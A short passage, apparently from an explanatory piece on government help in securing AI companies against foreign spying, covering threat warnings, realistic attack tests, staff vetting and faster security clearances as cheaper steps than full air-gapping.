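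Some help would cost the government even less. It could warn companies about specific spying operations, attack their systems in realistic tests and check staff for links to foreign intelligence services. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key employees so agencies can share secret warnings with them. These measures would improve security even at companies that never build an air gap, and the government could take them before deciding whether full isolation is worth the price.
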